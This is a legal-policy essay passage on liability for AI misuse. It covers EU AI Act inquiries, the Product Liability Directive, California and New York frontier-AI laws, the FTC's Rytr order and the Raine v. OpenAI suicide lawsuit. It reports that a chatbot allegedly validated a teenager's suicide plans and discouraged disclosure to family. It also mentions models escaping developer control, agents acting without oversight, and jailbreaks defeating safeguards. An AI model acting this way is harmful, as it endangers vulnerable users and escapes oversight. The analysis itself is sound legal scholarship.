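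Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

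On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open the investigations that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that a test meets that description once it reaches another company's servers. The companies could answer that they never meant to test anything outside the laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

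These cases may show how far the Commission trusts companies' accounts of their own precautions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The cases won't settle how robust a safeguard must be against jailbreaks, because no user was attacking the model.

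### Software as a product

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, but the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does. It replaces a 1985 law whose application to software was uncertain, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the manufacturer's servers. The preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

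A chatbot on sale before that date remains under the old law unless the manufacturer later modifies it substantially, in which case the preamble treats the modified version as reaching the market when it is modified. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so a claimant injured through it in 2027 might have to argue that an update had made it a new product. Developers replace their models so often that this problem shouldn't last long.

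The directive binds companies only through national law, which each member state must bring into line with it by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. They can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and in some circumstances can claim compensation from the state.

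Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What a person is entitled to expect depends on what the public at large may expect, not on the views of the particular victim or developer.

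Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and any safety rules that apply. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A teenager who enters a false birth date to get the adult version of ChatGPT fits that description well.

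A fraudster who works to bypass a filter does not fit easily within foreseeable misuse, and a developer would argue that deliberate crime is unreasonable by definition. The claimant could rely on another part of the preamble, under which a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective even if the third party who exploits it is a criminal. The comparison with hacking seems closer, because a jailbreak also exploits a weakness in the product. But hacking usually harms the product's owner, whereas a jailbreak often harms a stranger, and courts will have to decide how much safety strangers are entitled to expect.

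Under the directive, a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a developer can't exclude liability by contract. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A claimant who showed that Grok 4.5 did worse than Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests would still have to show that the public was entitled to expect more than Grok provided.

Developers may also have a defence in the rule that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had recommended applying grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare a chatbot's answer to that column. The claimant would reply that the complaint is about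 faulty software that should have stopped the answer, not about wrong information. That reply is persuasive where a safeguard failed, since a newspaper has no component that decides what each reader sees, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

### What anyone could have known

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The defence therefore doesn't help a manufacturer that failed to read the literature. The defence's standard differs from the "state of the art" in the AI Act, which concerns the methods a provider must use.

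The Court of Justice explained in 1997, in a case between the Commission and the United Kingdom, that the older version of this defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge available, provided that knowledge was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria whose findings appear only in a local journal, in Chinese. A manufacturer in Europe could hardly be expected to know of them. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak posted on a public forum would count as accessible, but one that circulates only in a closed chat group might not.

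But the defence applies to the defect, which a court could describe in two ways. It could treat the defect as one particular sequence of messages, in which case the developer may well prove that nobody could have discovered it. Or it could treat the defect as the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks, which researchers and developers have documented for years. Anthropic expects effective public jailbreaks of its classifiers to exist on up to one day in five. The broader description seems more natural, because engineers fix weaknesses in a safeguard rather than only blocking single messages.

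The directive excuses manufacturers for defects that were undiscoverable, but not for known defects that they couldn't fix. A developer that can't eliminate jailbreaks therefore has to argue that its product was never defective, because the public isn't entitled to expect a model that nobody can jailbreak.

The state-of-knowledge defence depends on what could be known throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. This matters more for software than for ordinary goods, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers never gives up control. If someone publishes a jailbreak in March and a victim suffers harm in June, the developer can't rely on what was known at the launch in January. It may also be liable for failing to supply a necessary update. Member states can remove the defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 law,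 so whether a developer can use it may depend on the country.

### A fraud case under both laws

Suppose an American company launches an AI assistant in the EU in January 2027. A fraudster jailbreaks it and has it write to Claire, a teacher in Lyon, as if it were her bank. The assistant answers her questions for two days, and she transfers €40,000 to the fraudster.

Under the AI Act, the regulator would ask whether the company had assessed and reduced the risks before the fraud. Article 9 doesn't apply if the assistant isn't a high-risk system. Article 55 applies if the underlying model is advanced enough, but a single fraud is far from a systemic risk. The Commission would have a stronger case if many people had lost money in the same way and the company had never considered whether its model made mass fraud easier. Claire can complain to the AI Office, but any fine would go to public funds.

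Her claim would probably also fail under the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A bank transfer that a victim makes under a false belief is the standard example of purely financial loss.

| What the fraud does | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Claire loses €40,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
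| Claire develops depression, which a doctor diagnoses | Yes, including treatment and lost earnings, but not the €40,000 |
| A program the fraudster sends destroys her family photographs | Yes, as loss of data that she didn't use for work |
| The fraudster deceives her brother's company instead | No, because only people can claim |

Suppose that Claire develops depression and that treatment and lost earnings cost her €12,000. The directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product, including people like Claire who aren't customers of the AI company. If the fraudster used the assistant through another firm's email app, she could sue the app maker or the developer of the model inside it, provided that the model's defect made the app defective. NIST's guidelines leave open which company in such a chain should answer for a fraud, but under the directive either would owe her the full amount,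 and they could then divide it between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

Claire needs evidence about a system she has never seen. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Records that developers keep because of the AI Act could become important evidence. Under the code, companies keep descriptions of their safeguards and tests for at least ten years after release, and claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. Their reports of serious incidents include an analysis of any bypassed safeguard. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing under the code, but the facts in the report could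 still help Claire.

The court must also presume a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm Claire suffered. This presumption is the most direct link between the two laws, but it probably doesn't help her. Article 55 mainly addresses dangers other than fraud against individuals, and the company could argue that the article protects the public in general. The presumption would be more useful to someone injured in a chemical attack.

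Whether the assistant was defective would then depend on how the fraudster got it to help. If it impersonated a bank in response to a plain request, Claire has a strong case. If the fraudster used a jailbreak that had been public for a month, her case is still good, because the company had time to respond. If specialists had needed 100 hours to find the method and nobody had used it before, the company could fairly say that the assistant was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

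Claire must also prove causation. The company will say that the fraudster could have written the messages by hand or used another model. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the causal link if she shows that it is likely. The two days of patient answers would help her more than the first message, since a fraudster with hundreds of victims couldn't have written that many answers alone.

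Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. Even if the court thinks the fraudster is 90% to blame, the company owes Claire the full €12,000 and has to recover what it can from the fraudster. Claire's own fault can reduce the award. If she ignored a clear warning from her bank and the court holds her 25% responsible, she gets €9,000. The rule on third parties is the directive's sharpest difference from Krook's proposal, under which a sophisticated jailbreak of a well-protected model would break the chain of causation. Under the directive, the court considers the quality of the safeguard when it decides whether there was a defect. If it finds one that contributed to the harm, the company is liable even though the fraudster is also to blame.

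European product law gives victims almost nothing for this kind of theft, the most common foreseeable misuse of a writing assistant, so Claire's claim for the stolen €40,000 depends on national law. In France, anyone whose fault causes a loss must compensate for it, even if the loss is purely financial, so she could sue the company for negligence. In Germany, she would generally have to prove that the company broke a law meant to protect people like her or harmed her intentionally and immorally. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

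### Whether the standards are precise enough

Some scholars think that broad standards suit software. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), the German liability expert Gerhard Wagner called the Commission's first draft of the Product Liability Directive a great leap forward that could become a model for the rest of the world. Since the 1980s, European courts have judged products from medicines to machinery by what people are entitled to expect, without setting one numerical threshold for them all. The Code of Practice leaves its terms open for a similar reason, stating that the best ways to make models safe are still developing and that companies should get credit for finding better ones.

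Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French specialist in the same field, was more doubtful, arguing in *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* (2019) that defectiveness is a poor basis for liability when an algorithm causes harm. Courts can compare a broken bottle with a sound one from the same factory, but they can't do this with an AI model because every copy has the same weaknesses. If they compare it with the safest competing model instead, every other model on the market looks defective. The rule that a product isn't defective just because a better one exists avoids that result, but it doesn't give courts another benchmark.

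In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer objected that an early version of the AI Act would have required developers to analyse the risks of every possible use in every high-risk field, many of them hypothetical. They preferred to regulate specific high-risk applications. The final Act partly addresses this objection by confining the heaviest duties for general-purpose models to systemic risks. The draft guidelines could revive the problem, because a developer that doesn't carefully exclude high-risk uses would have to manage the risks of all of them.

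The critics are right that a developer can't tell from either law how many jailbreaks are too many. This matters less at the extremes, since under any reasonable reading a model that grants plain requests for fraud is unacceptable and one that only a team of specialists can break is acceptable, but most products fall in between. The Commission could narrow that range without setting a numerical threshold by describing the attacker a safeguard must withstand, as the code already does for thieves.

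## Foreseeability in American statutes and FTC enforcement

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so state legislatures have had to decide how responsible developers should be for what their users do. The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that required adequate safeguards, but the laws those states ended up with mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, imposed an order on one company in 2024 because its customers might misuse its product, and withdrew the order a year later.

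### California's duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against "causing or materially enabling a critical harm" before releasing such a model. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A cyberattack would have counted whether the model carried it out or gave somebody precise instructions for it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

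The bill covered misuse through the word "enabling", because a model can enable an attack that a person carries out. It also covered copies that other people had modified, and it defined modification to include removing safeguards. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would therefore have had to consider what the model could do after someone retrained it not to refuse requests. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial retraining became the developer of the resulting model, which limited the original developer's responsibility.

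This responsibility for other people's conduct drew much of the opposition. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* says critics claimed the bill made developers "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called that virtually impossible. At the time the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Lawmakers later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence, and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to the change.

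The critics were wrong about the bill's text, but their worry was reasonable. Nobody can fully establish what a large model can do, so a developer couldn't be sure that a court would find its testing sufficient. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies resembles FAR.AI's argument that a developer whose model fails against known jailbreaks has fallen behind the state of the art.

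Developers would also have had to assess each year the risk that following their protocol would not prevent a critical harm. Lawmakers evidently thought a careful company's safeguards might still fail.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He then convened experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. California's next law followed that advice.

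### What counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

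- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable", but the rest of the definition excludes most everyday misuse. The invoice fraudsters in the earlier example took $20,000 from each victim, so they would need more than 50,000 victims to pass $1 billion, and all the thefts would have to count as one incident. Their fraud would probably be excluded anyway, because they direct the work themselves and the definition covers such crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal can therefore take an attack outside the definition by supervising the model closely. It is also unclear whether the definition covers the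 espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, because a court might call the operators' few interventions meaningful oversight.

For weapons, however, expert-level help counts even if a person directs every step. A developer may disregard information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This test of marginal risk has a stricter baseline than NIST's, because a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

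### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish a report that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarizes the risk assessments and their results. It must also summarize for the state the risks from its internal use of its models. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

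Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak alone is not an incident, so if researchers find a universal jailbreak for weapons questions and nobody uses it to cause harm, the developer has nothing to report under this rule. The state may therefore learn about a weak safeguard only after it has led to serious harm, although the developer will often have known about it for months.

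A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what it must, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

This arrangement can penalize companies for making more specific promises. Suppose one company's framework commits it to fixing any universal jailbreak within ten days, and it takes 30. The attorney general would have a clear case against it. A competitor that promised only to "take appropriate steps" could take 60 days and be much harder to fine. California doesn't set a minimum level of protection that would correct for this.

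Publishing the frameworks still puts some pressure on developers, because customers and journalists can compare what they publish. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person could use a developer's broken promise as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim. The legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it put this in its findings, not among the duties that the attorney general can enforce.

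### New York's clause on intervening people

New York initially went further. The State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through either a weapon of the kinds California lists or serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

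The bill also contained the most detailed American wording on misuse by somebody else. Harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted did not count as the developer's unless it met three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

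The clause was part of the definition of critical harm, so it also limited the risks a developer had to guard against before release. Nearly every chemical or biological attack involves a person, so the whole duty on weapons depended on these conditions.

Suppose a man jailbreaks a model, gets help with a chemical weapon and injures 120 people. The model was probably a substantial factor in the injuries if it solved a problem he couldn't solve himself, but probably not if it only repeated information from a textbook he already owned.

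The foreseeability condition is harder to apply because of the word "probable". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the condition as a narrower standard than California's. A developer can foresee many things that probably won't happen. Suppose a model has 500 million users, one in 50 million will try to build a weapon with it, and one attempt in 1,000 will succeed (all invented figures). The developer should expect about ten attempts, so at least one is almost certain, but the chance of a successful attack is only about 1%. The harm therefore meets the condition if "conduct" means trying, but not if it means carrying out the attack. Under the second reading, the developer isn't responsible for the kind of rare disaster the bill was meant to prevent.

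The condition about prevention determines how much an imperfect safeguard helps a developer's defense. A developer that relied on refusal training alone would have trouble defending itself, since Anthropic's published tests showed that classifiers stop most jailbreaks that get past refusal training. A developer whose good classifiers were bypassed by a method that took specialists 100 hours to find could argue that no reasonable measure would have stopped the attack. The word "mitigated" helps the state, because it would not have to show that a better safeguard would have prevented the harm entirely. It might be enough to show that faster detection would have reduced the number of injuries.

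Even when all three conditions were met, the bill let the developer argue that another person was responsible. It also did not give victims a right to sue under its provisions.

### The RAISE Act as amended

New York enacted the bill in December 2025, but the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) soon replaced the original article with one that largely copies SB 53. The new definitions contain no clause on intervening people. The section that had required appropriate safeguards and prohibited unreasonably risky deployments now covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements.

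| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some attacks, $500 million | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Link to the developer | Model caused or materially enabled the harm | The same, plus three conditions if a person intervened | Foreseeable and material risk that the developer will materially contribute |
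| Main duty on safeguards | Reasonable care | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |

The amendment lowers the casualty threshold and removes the difficult word "probable", so developers have to plan for more kinds of attack, but their plans no longer have to meet an outside standard. The loss of the intervening-person clause matters less than it seems, because the law mostly penalizes missing documents, false statements and broken promises, and seldom needs a rule about who caused an injury.

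New York kept a few stricter terms. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office funded by developers' fees. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, enforcement will not start until January 2027. As before, the attorney general enforces the act and victims can't sue under it, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains.

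### The FTC's case against Rytr

The state laws concern disasters, while the FTC's case against Rytr concerned fake product reviews, a much more common misuse. Rytr sells a writing assistant with 43 functions, such as drafting emails and story plots. In April 2021 it added one that wrote customer reviews from a few keywords. The complaint, described in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), alleged that the drafts often included details the user hadn't supplied, so a user who published one unchanged would almost certainly mislead shoppers. It also alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts.

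The agency accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The vote was three to two along party lines, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. Rytr settled, and the order became final in December 2024. It banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or advertised for that purpose. The order didn't ban a general assistant that could write a review on request, so the case depended heavily on how Rytr had presented its product.

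Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the same reasoning would make manufacturers of pencils, printers and word processors liable. An honest customer could use Rytr's tool for a first draft and correct the details. Ferguson accepted that a product with no real use except deception is illegal, but he argued that for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC must show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law.

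He drew on older cases to support this. In *Waltham Watch*, a clockmaker was liable because it had licensed its trademark to a company, knew the company was using the mark to deceive buyers, and did nothing. In the *Sony* case on video recorders, the Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for customers' copyright infringement because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The Court later ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster, which had distributed its software to promote infringement.

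The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, argued that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a person reviewing dog shampoo might read a draft that mentions shedding, remember that their dog has shed more since they started using it, and write a more useful review.

### Why the FTC withdrew the order

By December 2025, Ferguson was chairman of the FTC. President Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review past orders that burdened innovation. On 22 December, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr consented, and the commissioners voted two to none.

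In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive marketing material, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had actual or constructive knowledge of customers using the drafts illegally. It also did not identify any published fake reviews. The commissioners found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any injury would outweigh the benefits. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC announcement that the law doesn't allow the FTC to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

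The lack of published reviews was a serious gap in the case, but the commissioners were rather quick to dismiss the number of drafts. The review function was about three and a half years old when the FTC filed its complaint, so a subscriber with 10,000 drafts had averaged about eight a day since its launch. Rytr could produce three versions at a time, so that might mean fewer than three requests a day, but few people honestly review even one product every day for three years. A supplier that sees such figures arguably has reason to ask what the customer is doing.

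Ferguson's test, which the FTC applied to Rytr, requires more than ordinary foreseeability. A chair maker can foresee that some customers will stand on its chairs without knowing which ones. Under this test, the supplier must have reason to know about the particular customer who breaks the law. An AI developer that launched a general writing assistant would therefore be safe from this kind of FTC case, but less so once its monitoring had flagged an account for sending hundreds of messages in the name of other companies' suppliers. This might lead a developer to monitor less, though that may not protect it, because "reason to know" may cover what a company should have noticed.

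The decision doesn't bind courts that hear negligence or product liability claims, where judges apply different tests. It also doesn't establish how much credit a developer deserves for a safeguard that fails, because the complaint concerned a function that Rytr offered openly, with no jailbreak involved. A future commission could return to the 2024 view or bring a stronger case with evidence of published reviews.

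### Proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had several proposals before it but had enacted none. The most detailed on foreseeability is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It borrows California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" but adds help with cyber weapons to the risks it covers. A developer would therefore have to consider a hacker who uses a model to build such a weapon, even if the hacker directs the work. The help would count only if it was not publicly available.

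Under the July text, licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This test resembles Judge Hand's formula but can give a different result. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $1 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would halve those losses. Hand's formula would require the safeguard, because it costs less than the $500 million in expected losses it prevents. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the risk is already acceptable without the safeguard, and the definition permits more avoidable risk as a model's expected benefits grow.

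Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares later proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It reports that Democrat Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a regulator could consider likely misuse before anyone was harmed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That fits an AI agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative, but it fits a jailbreak less clearly. The user intends the harm and the developer doesn't, so Congress would need to specify whose intention counts.

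Other drafts deal with liability more directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A week earlier, senators from both parties had called for both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on how Congress defined that duty, the bill could bring back something like SB 1047's standard nationwide while displacing the laws that California and New York adopted instead.

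Developers are lobbying too. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

### Developers' warnings as evidence

In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the companies' own statements to show that they knew of the dangers. For example, it cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

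Most of the incidents in the complaint's opening pages involve AI agents acting without human control, not users defeating safeguards. In misuse cases, statements about AI's dangers are stronger evidence of foreseeability when they are specific. A chief executive's warning about biological attacks is good evidence that the company foresaw attempts to get help with them, but a remark that AI may end the world is almost no evidence that the speaker expected invoice fraud.

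VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation" and expect company lawyers to push for less of it. They say developers will probably respond that they often spoke about the dangers and worked to reduce them. SB 53 limits how much companies can withhold, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. The law imposes no such duty for fraud, fake reviews or self-harm, so a company that wants to leave less evidence of what it foresaw can still say less about the misuses that affect the most people.

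## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence that the user bypassed safeguards

The new American AI statutes deal mostly with disasters, so a family that blames a chatbot for one death has to rely on ordinary injury law. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that he misused the product, partly by getting around its safeguards.

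### What the family alleges

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, which his family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in autumn 2025. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o gave him information about methods, validated his plans and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

The parents bring their claims about design and warnings in both negligence and strict liability. Even under strict liability, the warnings claim covers only dangers that OpenAI knew of or could have known of. The parents say OpenAI should have warned users about emotional dependency, protections that weaken in long conversations, and how easily users can bypass them. They also claim for wrongful death and unfair business practices, and they seek damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT.

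A central allegation is that OpenAI loosened its own rules for the model. The complaint quotes three versions.

| Date | Rule on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" |
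| February 2025 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm, and take extra care in risky situations; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

OpenAI made the first change five days before it launched GPT-4o and the second two months before Adam died. The family says the company made them to keep people talking to ChatGPT.

The family reads the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted wording is narrower. A user who says that life feels pointless isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm. A flat refusal can also be a poor reply to someone in distress, and OpenAI later worked with clinicians to develop much fuller replies. Other clinicians prefer a firmer line, and the family cites a September 2025 open letter in which a group of them recommended that ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and directing the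 user to people who can help. The instruction never to quit the conversation is harder to defend, because it kept the model from ending a conversation that had become dangerous.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. No system ended the conversations or alerted anyone, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

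The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They add that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-question test, but 73.5% in a later test that used conversations with several turns. The later test may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

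### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. According to the company, Adam told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them.

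OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit attributes any harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI relies on its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI's lawyers say Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to avoid the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists two further defences, comparative fault and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

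Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He argued that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave. According to the complaint, ChatGPT often gave no warning, even at the start of an exchange, so Adam sometimes had nothing to bypass.

OpenAI accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively and has given the court full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check what followed the 100 referrals. A referral would be good evidence for OpenAI if it ended a dangerous exchange, but very weak evidence if the model supplied the dangerous information just afterwards.

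### California's two tests for a defective design

California's rules on design defects come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site when its load of lumber began to fall. He jumped out, and some of the lumber hit him. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The California Supreme Court rejected that instruction and held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests.

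Under the consumer-expectation test, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Once the injured person shows that the design helped cause the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. They may also judge the design with hindsight, which Judge Hand's formula for negligence doesn't allow.

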